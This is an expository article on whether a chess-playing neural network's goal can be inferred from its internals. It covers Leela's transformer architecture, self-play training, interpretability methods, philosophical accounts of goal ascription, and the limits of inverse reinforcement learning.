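# Inferring the Goal of a Game-Playing Neural Network from Its Internals

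## How a chess network is built, trained and examined

A chess network is a neural network that takes a chess position as input and returns a probability for each legal move and a forecast of the game's result. Like other neural networks, it is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. Its coefficients, called weights, start at random values, and training adjusts them through a very large number of small corrections. The best-known chess network is part of AlphaZero, the program with which DeepMind showed in 2017 that a system could become superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without human games to learn from. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, often work on Leela, largely because anyone can download its weights.

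Suppose someone receives the weights of a strong chess network with no statement of its purpose. They can run the network on any position, read every number it computes while choosing a move, and overwrite any of those numbers to see the effect. The obvious guess, that the network is trying to win at chess, may well be right, but it comes from knowing why people build chess programs rather than from the weights. The same architecture is also used for networks that reproduce the mistakes of club players. How well someone can tell such cases apart by inspecting the numbers depends on how training shaped those numbers and on what the available tools can detect.

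### From a position to a move

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a Leela network with the file name T82-768x15x24h, the strongest that the project officially supported when they began. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) studied the same network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. It has 15 layers. Sandmann and colleagues count about 95 million parameters, while Jenner and colleagues give 109 million. In one example from Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White's only winning move is to sacrifice a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 with checkmate.

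The network is a transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models. It processes a sequence of items called tokens, which are fragments of words in a language model and the 64 squares of the board in Leela. For each square, the input holds 112 numbers, mostly zeros and ones, which record what stands there now and what stood there in the seven preceding positions, along with castling rights, repetitions and the count towards the fifty-move draw. Another 64 numbers mark the squares that some piece could reach from this one in a single move. The encoding also turns the board so that the side to move always plays from the same end. A first multiplication converts the 176 numbers for each square into 768 activations, which are numbers the network computes for one particular input. The weights stay the same for every position.

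Fifteen layers then revise the 768 numbers on each square, and each layer does so in two steps. The first, attention, moves information between squares. A layer has 24 attention heads, and each head computes for square $i$ a weighted sum over all squares $j$,

$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W^V ,$$

where $x_j$ is the current activation vector on square $j$, $W^V$ is a learned matrix, and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to one. The head derives $\alpha_{ij}$ from a comparison of the two squares' activations, to which Leela adds a term that depends on the whole board. Some heads put their weight on the squares a rook could reach, and such a head can carry information between d4 and h4. In the second step, a small feed-forward network processes each square on its own. Both steps add their result to what the square already held and then rescale the total, so every square has a running sum,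 known as the residual stream, that passes from the first layer to the last.

The stack ends in three output heads, which are unrelated to attention heads. The policy head computes two vectors for each square, one for moves that start there and one for moves that end there. The score of a move is the product of the start square's start vector and the destination square's destination vector. The score of the knight move therefore depends directly on the final activations of only two squares, the knight's own and g6. Promotions get a separate calculation. The program then deletes illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities.

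The value head compresses each square to 32 numbers, joins the results from all 64 squares and reduces them to probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. AlphaZero's value head output a single number instead. A third head estimates how many moves remain in the game.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the Leela developers Monroe and Chalmers, gives an example of a network's output. It describes a position in which the weaker side can build a fortress, a defensive set-up that the opponent cannot break. Their network, a larger relative of T82, gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and forecast a 2.2% chance of a win, 76.3% of a draw and 21.5% of a loss. It produced all of this in a single pass through its layers, during which no program makes a move on a board and looks at the result. The pass takes the same amount of arithmetic for a trivial recapture as for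 a deep sacrifice.

AlphaZero and the older Leela networks used a convolutional body instead of a transformer. Each convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring squares, but chess pieces can act over long distances. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024), the move choices of a newer transformer called BT4 are 270 Elo points stronger than those of the project's best convolutional network. (Elo is the rating scale of competitive chess; a lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of about 91%.) BT4 now heads Leela Chess Zero's list of published networks and plays for the project in engine tournaments, but T82 has been studied more.

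### Training by self-play

Self-play training uses a second component, Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move of a training game, the search builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. It starts again and again at the root and, in each position on the way down, follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N_a} .$$

$P_a$ is the probability that the policy head gives to the move, $N_a$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the sum of these counts over all moves in the position, $Q_a$ is the average evaluation of the positions found beneath the move, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search therefore tries moves that the policy head favours, but keeps returning to them only if the positions that follow turn out well. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once. The search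 then takes the win probability minus the loss probability and averages it into the $Q$ value of every move on the path to that position, reversing the sign at each turn because one player's gain is the other's loss.

The visit counts at the root then become the lesson. If 540 of 600 visits went through the knight move to g6, the target probability for that move is 0.9. Training changes the weights to reduce the two quantities

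$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\sum_m \pi(m)\log\hat\pi(m), \qquad L_{\text{value}} = -\sum_r v(r)\log\hat v(r),$$

where $\pi$ is the distribution of visits over moves $m$, $v$ puts all its weight on the result $r$ that the game in fact had, and the hats mark the network's own outputs. A better network guides the search better, the better search supplies better targets, and so the cycle continues.

Neither formula contains a reward for winning. The policy head learns to match the outcome of a search, and the value head learns to predict the game's result. Winning influences training indirectly, because the search favors moves with high evaluations and final results serve as labels. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) contrasts AlphaZero, which is trained to evaluate positions accurately under the assumption of optimal play, with human players, who have different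 motives. The training objective can also include auxiliary targets. Monroe and Chalmers add several, including a flattened version of the visit distribution and a prediction of the network's own evaluation error, because these speed up learning.

Jenner and colleagues report that T82's developers trained it on the recorded searches of an earlier model rather than on its own games. Monroe and Chalmers likewise used a fixed collection of 500 million games and found no loss of quality in early tests. The training targets are the same kind as in the self-play cycle, so these can reasonably still be called self-play networks. But the results of T82's own games never changed its weights, so an account of its goal that begins "it was rewarded for winning" would be inaccurate.

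### The network and the engine

A chess network is one part of an engine, the program that plays in tournaments. The engine also contains a tree search and the rules of chess, both written by programmers in ordinary code that anyone can read. When the search reaches a checkmate, a stalemate or a draw by rule, this code recognises the result and scores it exactly, without running the network. The system's only explicit definition of a win is therefore in this code, not in the network's weights.

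*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) shows how much the surrounding code contributes. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues entered the same networks in a tournament with and without search, and tested them on 10,000 puzzles.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy head only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value head only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, search with 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
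| Leela T82, policy head only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela T82, value head only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela T82, search with 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |

(Ruoss and colleagues list T82 as convolutional. It is the transformer described above.)

Search adds well over 500 points to either policy head. Even the rows for the value head involve some search, because a program that plays from evaluations has to try each legal move and compare the resulting positions, which amounts to a search one move deep. An engine's games are therefore poor evidence about its network. If Leela finds a mate in tournament play, the search may have found it. Jenner and colleagues avoid this problem by studying the policy head's output from a single pass, and Sandmann and colleagues do the same for their main claims.

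### Networks trained by imitation

Other strong chess networks never learned from self-play. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison because it uses one architecture for two purposes. Trained on engine self-play, the architecture strengthened Leela by more than 100 Elo points. Trained on human blitz games from Lichess, with both players' ratings as an extra input, it became Maia-3, a family of networks that predict what a person of a given strength will play. The largest correctly predicts the human's move 57.1% of the time. Maia-3 is right to predict a blunder whenever a player of that rating would make it. Its value head also predicts results, but for games between fallible people, so a high win probability can mean only that opponents of this strength usually go wrong.

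Ruoss and colleagues built a different kind of imitator by training transformers of up to 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, the leading conventional engine. Stockfish estimated the winning chances of every legal move in the positions of 10 million Lichess games, and the training targets included no game results. The largest transformer reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, without using search. Its play would be hard to distinguish from that of a self-play network of similar strength. Someone who examines a network's weights without knowing how it was trained therefore has to consider all of these origins.

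### The instruments

Techniques for examining such a network differ most importantly in whether they show that information is present in the activations or that the network uses it to choose its move. Presence alone is a weak finding in chess, because the input describes the position completely. Any fact about the position can therefore in principle be recovered from the activations, even if it has little or no effect on the output.

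A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used probes to look for a broad range of human chess concepts, including the bishop pair (having both bishops). The probes detected the bishop pair most clearly in the middle to late layers and late in training, according to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026). A probe shows only that information is present in the activations, and it has to be small because a powerful one could work out the answer itself. To check for this, Jenner and colleagues trained the same probe on Leela and on a copy of Leela with random weights. It predicted the destination of White's move after next with 92% accuracy on the real network and 15% on the random copy.

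The logit lens needs no training. It passes an intermediate layer's activations through the output head to show what the network would output at that depth. Sandmann and colleagues adapted it to Leela by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero and applying the policy head to what remained. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the early layers gave captures, layer 9 gave checks, layer 12 gave a quiet rook move, and only the final output gave the correct knight sacrifice. Like a probe, the lens provides evidence that information is present, but its evidence is more telling because the information is already in a form the policy head can use. Later layers may still discard it.

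Probes look for what the researcher thought of beforehand. To find units of meaning without a list, researchers look for features, directions or units in the activations that each respond to one recognisable property of the input. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so the usual method is sparse decomposition, which rewrites activations or layers as a few active features at a time from a large learned dictionary. A sparse autoencoder does this for activations. A transcoder does it for a feed-forward step: from the input $x$ it computes

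$$z = \text{Top-}K(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat y = W_D z + b_D ,$$

keeping only the $K$ largest entries of $z$, and training makes $\hat y$ as close as possible to the output of the original step. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, decomposed BT4 in this way, with a matching method for attention. One feature in layer 6 responds to enemy pieces that a pawn can capture. Of the squares where it was active, 97.0% fitted that description (its precision), and it was active on 86.6% of the squares that did (its recall). Figures like these establish what a feature responds to, hence presence. They leave open whether the move would change without it.

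To show that a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene on its activations. In activation patching, they run the network on two positions, replace some activations from the first run with those from the second, and measure how the output changes. For the knight sacrifice, Jenner and colleagues made a second position that differed on the square h6, then transferred activations from it one square and one layer at a time. In the middle layers, patching h4, where the rook would land two moves later, sharply lowered the probability of the knight move, while patching most other squares made little difference. So the network was using information stored on h4. The choice of positions determines which information patching can reveal, because it detects only information that differs between them.

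Ablation removes a component, usually by setting it to zero. In the same puzzle, the natural target is the single attention weight that one head in layer 12 uses to pass information from h4 to g6. If the knight move then becomes less likely, the network was using that connection. Because damage anywhere might make a network play worse, Jenner and colleagues compared the effect, as a control, with that of deleting the head's other 4,095 attention weights together.

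Steering adds a chosen vector $v$ to the activations, $h' = h + \alpha v$, to change the network's behaviour in a chosen way, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $v$ is a feature's own contribution and $\alpha = -1$, steering deletes the feature, which is how Lin and colleagues test whether their features affect the move. Sandmann and colleagues instead computed a direction along which Leela's choices give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats. When they subtracted it at layer 13, the network solved more puzzles, while random vectors of the same size helped much less. This shows that the direction can influence the move. It is weaker evidence that the network relies on that direction in ordinary play, since a large enough push may produce activations that no real position would.

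## What it could mean for a chess network to have a goal

Patching and steering can show that information affects a network's move, but they cannot by themselves show that the information is a goal, since most of what affects a move, such as which pieces attack which squares, is not a goal. A researcher looking for a goal has to decide what would count as one, and for a trained network the word has at least three meanings. The training objective is the quantity that training adjusted the network to improve. An ascribed goal is one that an observer attributes to a system because doing so predicts its behaviour well. A represented goal is a state of the activations or weights that encodes a goal and causes the choice of action.

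One could describe T82, the Leela network that most of the research examines, as trying to give checkmate, trying to win, trying to avoid losing, or merely choosing the move a search would choose. In most positions, all four descriptions imply the same move.

### What the four descriptions disagree about

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) defines a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions of experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Whatever the goal does not distinguish falls into one class. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat all routes there as the same, while someone who also wants coffee has to distinguish routes that pass a café from those that don't. Similarly, every chess game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and a goal that concerns only the result puts all wins into one class,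 however they came about.

Let a move $m$ lead to a win with probability $w(m)$, a draw with probability $d(m)$ and a loss with probability $l(m)$. If a win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a draw some number $t$ between them, the worth of the move is

$$U_t(m) = w(m) + t\,d(m).$$

Taken strictly, "win the game" means $t=0$, so a draw is no better than a loss. "Avoid losing" means $t=1$. The search in AlphaZero and Leela uses $w-l$, which ranks moves exactly as $t=\tfrac12$ does, because $w-l = 2(w+\tfrac12 d)-1$.

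The fortress position in Monroe and Chalmers has a forecast of 2.2% for a win and 76.3% for a draw. Consider a hypothetical alternative move that offers 10% wins, 30% draws and 60% losses. If a draw is worth nothing ($t=0$), the alternative is better, scoring 0.10 against 0.022. If a draw is worth half a win ($t=\tfrac12$), the fortress is better, scoring about 0.40 against 0.25. The preference switches at a $t$ of roughly 0.17. "Win" and "avoid losing" are therefore different goals, but only a choice between risk and safety can distinguish them.

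On the board alone, "give checkmate" and "win" describe the same final positions. People also win when an opponent resigns or runs out of time, but T82's input contains neither a clock nor any sign of resignation. "Choose the move a search would choose" does not mention a result.

### The training objective

The training code and training data provide evidence about the training objective. For T82, they support the fourth description, because the policy head learned to match a search. Winning influenced this training indirectly, and checkmate did so even more indirectly. The objective does not include avoiding losses as a separate aim.

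Someone who has only the weights cannot look up the training objective. Knowing it would not settle what goal the network has, because the objective guided how the weights were set but plays no part when the finished network chooses a move. Any internal process that produced the right outputs on the training positions would have satisfied the objective equally well. A researcher who knows the objective can still use it to draw up a short list of goals worth testing.

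### The intentional stance

In *Brainstorms* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess computer to explain when it makes sense to attribute beliefs and desires to an object. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes the passage at length and criticises the view behind it. Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict the computer's next move. One can work it out from knowledge of the program, assuming nothing breaks down (the design stance). One can trace the machine's physical states through the laws of nature (the physical stance), which would work in principle but which Dennett calls a "pointless and herculean labor". Or one can ask what a good move would be, given the information the computer has, and expect that move (the intentional stance). Dennett calls any object whose behaviour people can usefully predict in this third way an intentional system, and he thinks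 there is no further question of whether it really has beliefs and desires.

A neural network fits this scheme a little awkwardly. Its engineers know the architecture and the training procedure, but they did not design the computation that training produced, so the design stance is of little use. Anyone can predict T82's next move perfectly by running T82, so an ascribed goal is useful only if it is shorter than the network or helps people predict moves in positions they have not yet tried.

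By that standard, "choose the move a search would choose" is a demanding description, since an observer has to run a search for every position to use it. "Win" is much shorter, but the observer has to be good enough at chess to see which moves win. When the network has to choose between a safe draw and a risky attempt to win, its choice is evidence about $t$. On Dennett's view, two of these descriptions can both be correct if both predict well.

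In the most quoted example from *Brainstorms*, a programmer says of a chess program that it thinks it should get its queen out early. *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) discusses the case in detail. The remark seems to capture what guides the program's play, yet nothing in the program represents earliness or bringing out queens. The philosopher Robert Cummins suggested how this could happen. Suppose the program prefers aggressive moves and prefers to move less valuable pieces before more valuable ones. Less valuable pieces can make few aggressive moves early in a game, so the queen soon comes out, although neither preference is specifically about the queen.

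Dennett concludes that the programmer was right anyway, which seems fair for someone preparing to play the program. But the attribution and Cummins's two preferences predict the same moves only in ordinary openings. If the game began from an unusual position in which a bishop could attack something at once, the two preferences would favour the bishop, while the attribution would still predict a queen move. An ascribed goal can predict moves very well in the positions that suggested it and fail in others, and the moves alone don't show where it will fail.

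Stich objects to a different part of Dennett's view, the assumption that the system is rational. He argues that this assumption leaves no coherent way to describe a mistake. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives the wrong change, people assume that he is not yet good at sums, not that he has strange beliefs about quarters or wants to cheat them. T82's policy head missed about one puzzle in nine when Ruoss and colleagues tested it. A strictly rational reading would have to attribute each failure to missing information or an unusual aim, but it is more likely that the network calculated badly. Attributing a goal to a chess network therefore also requires an assumption about its skill, and a poor move can be evidence against either.

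### A goal as a cause inside the network

Many philosophers think Dennett's account leaves out how beliefs and desires explain behaviour. Chandler traces this objection to Donald Davidson and Jerry Fodor. Davidson argued in 1963 that a causal account was the only promising way to connect reasons with actions. Fodor held that attributing a belief or desire explains behaviour only if it identifies an inner state that helps cause that behaviour. He gave the example of the planets, which move in accordance with Kepler's laws. No state representing those laws causes their motion, so it would be wrong to say that the planets know them.

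The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes the same division in the theory of belief. Representationalists think that having a belief requires the right inner states. Dispositionalists think it depends on the pattern of actual and possible behaviour, so they would say that a visitor from space who became a tax lawyer and a football fan had beliefs about tax and football, whatever was inside his head.

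Stich describes two imaginary robots from *Brainstorms* that illustrate the difference. Ruth's internal processes model those of a person called Mary. Sally responds to every input as Ruth does but computes her responses by another method. The two are indistinguishable from the intentional stance. Leela and the transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations are a rough counterpart in chess, since both play strongly but learned to do so in different ways. If a network's goal is whatever goal the intentional stance ascribes to it, two such networks that made the same moves would have the same goal by definition. A realist would still have to examine their internals to find out whether they do.

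A realist would look for an explicit representation of the goal. Dennett himself gave a demanding definition of explicit representation in a 1982 paper that Chandler quotes. It must be a physically structured object in the functionally relevant place, with a meaning and some mechanism that reads it. Activations can meet this definition, because later layers take them as input. But Chandler notes a widespread feeling that information spread over a network's connection strengths (its weights) is not information *for* the system, since the system cannot reason with it or assess whether it is true. It is therefore more contestable to claim that T82 stores a goal in its weights than that a goal appears in its activations.

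A representation can have a meaning and affect a network's moves without being a goal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, the representational theory of mind holds that believing something and hoping for it are different relations to the same inner representation. A chess network's value head is trained to forecast results, so a direction in the activations that encodes "White wins" and affects the move might work as a forecast, a target or both. If it works as a target, replacing it with "the game is drawn" should lead to skilful moves that make a draw more likely. If the network simply played worse after the replacement, that would show only that the information mattered.

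T82 could encode "give checkmate" in a state that marks squares from which a piece could give checkmate. It could encode "win" in a more general state that responds to any winning position, including quiet endgames where checkmate is still far off. "Avoid losing" would require a state that is active when T82 is in danger of losing and inactive once a draw is secure. It is less clear what state would encode "choose the move a search would choose". A pocket calculator follows the rules of arithmetic without representing them, and a network could similarly match a search without representing searches or the aim of matching them. T82 may not represent any goal.

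Chandler proposes a position between Dennett's and Fodor's. A system tacitly desires an outcome if its behaviour has the function of bringing that outcome about, even if no inner state represents the outcome. This rules out the planets, because their motion has no function. In the queen example, the program tacitly desires to get the queen out if the programmers built the two preferences for that purpose, but the queen's early appearance is a side effect if they never thought of it. Under this proposal, T82's goal depends partly on its training history, so somebody who has only the weights would again lack a fact needed to determine the goal.

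### How finely a goal can be described

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise both behavioural and internal methods of detecting goals, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their first premise is that every measure needs a goal to measure against. An observer of behaviour has to choose a utility function before testing how well it predicts a system's choices (the next section gives the numerical version). A researcher who studies internals has to label systems with their goals before training a probe on them. Both methods depend on someone being able to list the candidate goals and specify each precisely enough to test.

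The second premise is that goals have no natural level of detail. If the propositions $p_1,\dots,p_n$ describe the state a system aims at, adding $p_{n+1}$ describes a narrower state, and the same behaviour will often fit both. A tennis player may want to win the match, to win it by a certain margin, or to win it within a certain time. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard think that deciding between such descriptions would require definitions too exact to be practical outside toy examples.

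They add that each approach brings in further assumptions. Behavioural measures depend on how the observer models the situation. For example, if every path in a maze ends in the same black hole, a mouse's random wandering is indistinguishable from the best way of reaching the hole. Internal measures are difficult because different systems, or even one system, can implement the same goal in quite different ways. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse may have learned to look for something yellow and still be directed at cheese, because the yellow thing in its surroundings is cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that measurements of goal-directedness show how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property that the system has on its own.

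They support the point about implementation with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor nonlinear classifiers did better than chance. This is decent evidence that no label for the task sits in the same place in every network, but much weaker evidence that a given network's task can't be discovered. Anyone could run such a network on points from both tasks and see which task's points it separates. Most work on chess networks likewise examines a single network while it processes chosen inputs.

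The second premise is weaker in chess, because the rules fix the possible results and there is no margin of victory. As $t$ varies from 0 to 1, the formula covers every goal that depends only on the result and that ranks a win at least as high as a draw and a draw at least as high as a loss. These goals differ only in the value of $t$, so an observer does not have to think of them one by one. There is still an open-ended set of goals that concern how the game goes, such as winning quickly, winning with the queen still on the board, or winning without ever being in danger.

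But many of these refinements can be tested. If "win with the queen still on the board" describes a network better than "win" does, the network should sometimes accept a slightly lower chance of winning to keep the queen, or at least prefer keeping it when two moves are equally sure to win. If it never does either, wins with and without a queen belong to one class, in Amir and colleagues' terms. Some refinements can't be tested this way. No ordinary position distinguishes "give checkmate" from "win", and in an endgame where every legal move draws, the network's choice is consistent with any value of $t$, much as the mouse's wandering is consistent with the black hole.

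Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the usual formal models treat one agent in a random world, whereas real agents respond to one another. In their example, two mice look for the same cheese, and one cannot tell whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The difficulty is milder in chess, because both players see the whole board and take turns, so a move cannot conceal facts about the position. But a move's value still depends on the replies the player expects, and a move that looks cautious against a perfect opponent may look like a missed win against a weak one.

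The last step of the argument, that a measure which depends on a framework is not objective, is open to dispute. Two researchers who agree on a list of candidate goals and on a test can expect the same answer about the same network, and that answer can be wrong. The answer is relative to the list, which is a real limit but a smaller one than the paper's title suggests. Rajcic and Søgaard are "amenable" to the reply that such measures are useful heuristics, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the methods in suitable settings. In chess, even a coarse description of the goal supports useful predictions. Someone who knows only that T82 plays to win can expect it to give up a knight for a forced mate and to refuse a free queen that would let the opponent mate. These predictions hold under many finer descriptions of the goal, so researchers can make them without first choosing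 among those descriptions.

### The goal of an imitator

Maia-3 predicts the moves of human players at a given rating, which makes its goal harder to identify. Suppose that it receives a position with the ratings of two beginners and gives the highest probability to a move that loses the queen. This is a blunder if its goal is to win, but a correct answer if its goal is to predict and beginners do usually play that move. Dennett's method relies on what it would be rational to do, so it favours prediction as the goal, because the output is then not a mistake. But Stich's example of the lemonade stand suggests that people also understand how someone can want to win and be bad at it, and "tries to win with a beginner's skill" predicts the same move.

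Changing the player's rating does not distinguish between the two descriptions, since we would expect better moves from a stronger player under both. Changing the player's purpose is slightly more informative. Some people play for a draw or lose deliberately. If the preceding moves showed this and the network's predictions changed to match, a fixed goal of winning would no longer fit, but "accurate prediction" and "whatever the player is after" both would.

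One could try to separate these by letting the imitator play whole games. If it pursued accurate prediction as an end, it might steer towards positions in which the opponent's reply is obvious. Maia-3's training does not reward such steering, because each prediction is compared with a move that a person has already played, and no output can change which position comes next. Without such steering, "accurate prediction" describes the training objective, and calling it the network's goal adds little.

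Examining a network's internals also leaves open whether it has a goal or only represents someone else's. A good imitator may well encode that the player wants a draw, and this encoding would help cause its output. The encoding therefore meets the definition of a represented goal, but it could equally be a belief about the player's goal. In a person, the two have different effects, because knowing that an opponent wants a draw is no reason to want one. In an imitator that only outputs the move it expects the player to make, they have the same effect, so there may be no basis for distinguishing them. It seems safer to say that such a network encodes the player's goal than that it has adopted that goal.

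T82 is also an imitator, because its policy head learned to match the searches of an earlier model. This makes it more like Maia-3 than the word "self-play" suggests, but a search always ranks positions by $w-l$, whereas people play for many different purposes. Imitating a search therefore leads to nearly the same moves as trying to win, except in positions where the search was too shallow and chose badly. A policy head that repeats the bad choice fits the description "choose the move a search would choose", but lack of skill would produce the same move.

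## What a network's moves can and cannot show about its goal

Anyone with a chess network's weights can collect as many of its moves as they like, along with the probability it gives to every alternative. The standard way to infer a goal from choices is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of a task, and a system is trained to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour maximises.

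*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave methods for inferring a reward function from a system's whole policy (the rule that determines what it does in every state) or from only some recorded runs. Researchers have a chess network's whole policy in the sense that they can see what move it chooses in any position. But in every case Ng and Russell considered, many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

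### Different rewards, the same moves

Let $s$ be a position with the network to move, $a$ its move, and $s'$ the position after the opponent's reply. A reward function gives a number $R(s,a,s')$ to each such step, and the return of a game is

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where the discount $\gamma$, which is at most 1, can make later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal for $R$ if no other policy has a higher expected return.

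If $R$ is zero everywhere, every policy has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including T82's and one that moves at random. The all-zero reward is therefore always a possible solution, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant doesn't change which policies are optimal, because it multiplies every return by the same constant.

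A less obvious change is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each position a number and is zero once the game is over, and let

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a game of $n$ steps, the added terms come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0),$$

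because every term in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains depends only on the starting position. It shifts the return of every possible game by the same amount, so the best moves stay the same.

For example, suppose material is level and a knight sacrifice leads to mate, while the best alternative wins a pawn but only draws. Let $R$ be 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 otherwise. Let $\gamma=1$, and let $\Phi$ be the player's material lead, counting a pawn as 1 and a knight as 3.

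| Step | $R$ | $R'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice the knight | 0 | −3 |
| Give mate | 1 | 1 + 0 − (−3) = 4 |
| **Total** | **1** | **1** |
| Win a pawn | 0 | 1 |
| Draw | ½ | ½ + 0 − 1 = −½ |
| **Total** | **½** | **½** |

The sacrifice scores higher under both rewards, by the same margin. Step by step, $R'$ looks like the reward of a player who cares about material, but it subtracts the credit for any material lead when the game ends. The two rewards agree about complete games, so this ambiguity matters little for working out what the player ultimately wants. It matters more when reading a network's internals, because an internal score that rises with each capture does not show that the network values material for its own sake.

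*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that even unlimited data on a perfect player's policy leaves much more ambiguity about its reward function than shaping alone accounts for. For example, a reward function that gives 0 for a best move and −1 for any other always fits, though it gives no reward for winning itself. It describes a player who only wants to make correct moves, which is close to the description "choose the move a search would choose". No record of perfect play could distinguish that player from one who wants to win.

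A player's errors can help reveal its goal. Suppose that a player is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it picks each move with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta A)$, where $A$ is the move's value relative to the best move and $\beta$ measures how reliably the player picks better moves. Worse errors are then rarer, so an error's frequency indicates how much value it loses. Skalse and colleagues prove that for a known $\beta$ this policy determines the reward except for potential shaping and transfers of reward between the possible outcomes of a single move. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) also inferred more about the reward from players whose objective includes some randomness than from perfect ones. T82 gives a probability to every move, but nothing guarantees that the visit shares it learned from follow the Boltzmann formula.

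Transfers of reward between outcomes matter when the opponent changes. Suppose that after a certain move the opponent blunders half the time and finds the right reply half the time. A reward of 1 for the blunder and 0 for the right reply averages ½, and so does the reverse. Against an opponent who never blunders, the move is worth 0 under the first reward and 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the environment responds differently from before, a reward inferred from the old behaviour may have any expected value at all. In chess, researchers can avoid the problem by considering only goals that concern the final result, but then they are assuming that the network has such a goal rather than learning it from its moves.

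Skalse and colleagues suggest reducing the ambiguity by observing behaviour in several environments. This is hard to do with T82. A person who learned that stalemate now counts as a win would play differently, but T82's input cannot encode a change in the rules.

### Goals and errors

So far we have assumed that the researcher knows how the player turns a goal into moves. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They divide behaviour into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, the process, good or bad, that turns the reward into a policy $\pi$, so that $p(R)=\pi$. They were writing about humans, but the argument applies to any imperfect player.

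For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. T82 might have no preferences and a planner that produces its moves regardless. It might be rewarded for making exactly the moves it makes. Or it might be rewarded for losing and have a planner that chooses the moves that earn the least reward. In general, if $(p,R)$ fits the behaviour, so does a pair with reward $-R$ and a planner that reverses the sign of the reward before applying $p$.

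Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Applying $p$ to $R$ in any pair that fits gives the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A planner that ignores the reward needs only the policy and a few more lines of code, so it is already close to the minimum. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a few lines. These results assume a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that a sensible account of a person's goals and biases would be more complex than these absurd ones, but they support this with informal arguments.

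A chess network is an easier case than a person. The short description "it plays to win, about as well as a modest search" predicts most of T82's moves. A planner that reproduces T82 exactly has to contain the equivalent of millions of weights, so the short description is much better if we accept approximate predictions. But the opposite description, that T82 wants to lose and is consistently wrong about how, is almost as short and predicts the moves equally well. We rule it out by assuming that players tend to choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, because we can't derive them from observation alone, and they hope that a few will be enough.

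That assumption is not enough to tell similar goals apart. In the earlier choice between the fortress and the riskier gamble, a network that picks the fortress may have a goal that gives draws some value. Or its goal may be only to win, and it may have estimated the gamble's chance of winning at less than the fortress's 2.2%, when it is actually 10%.

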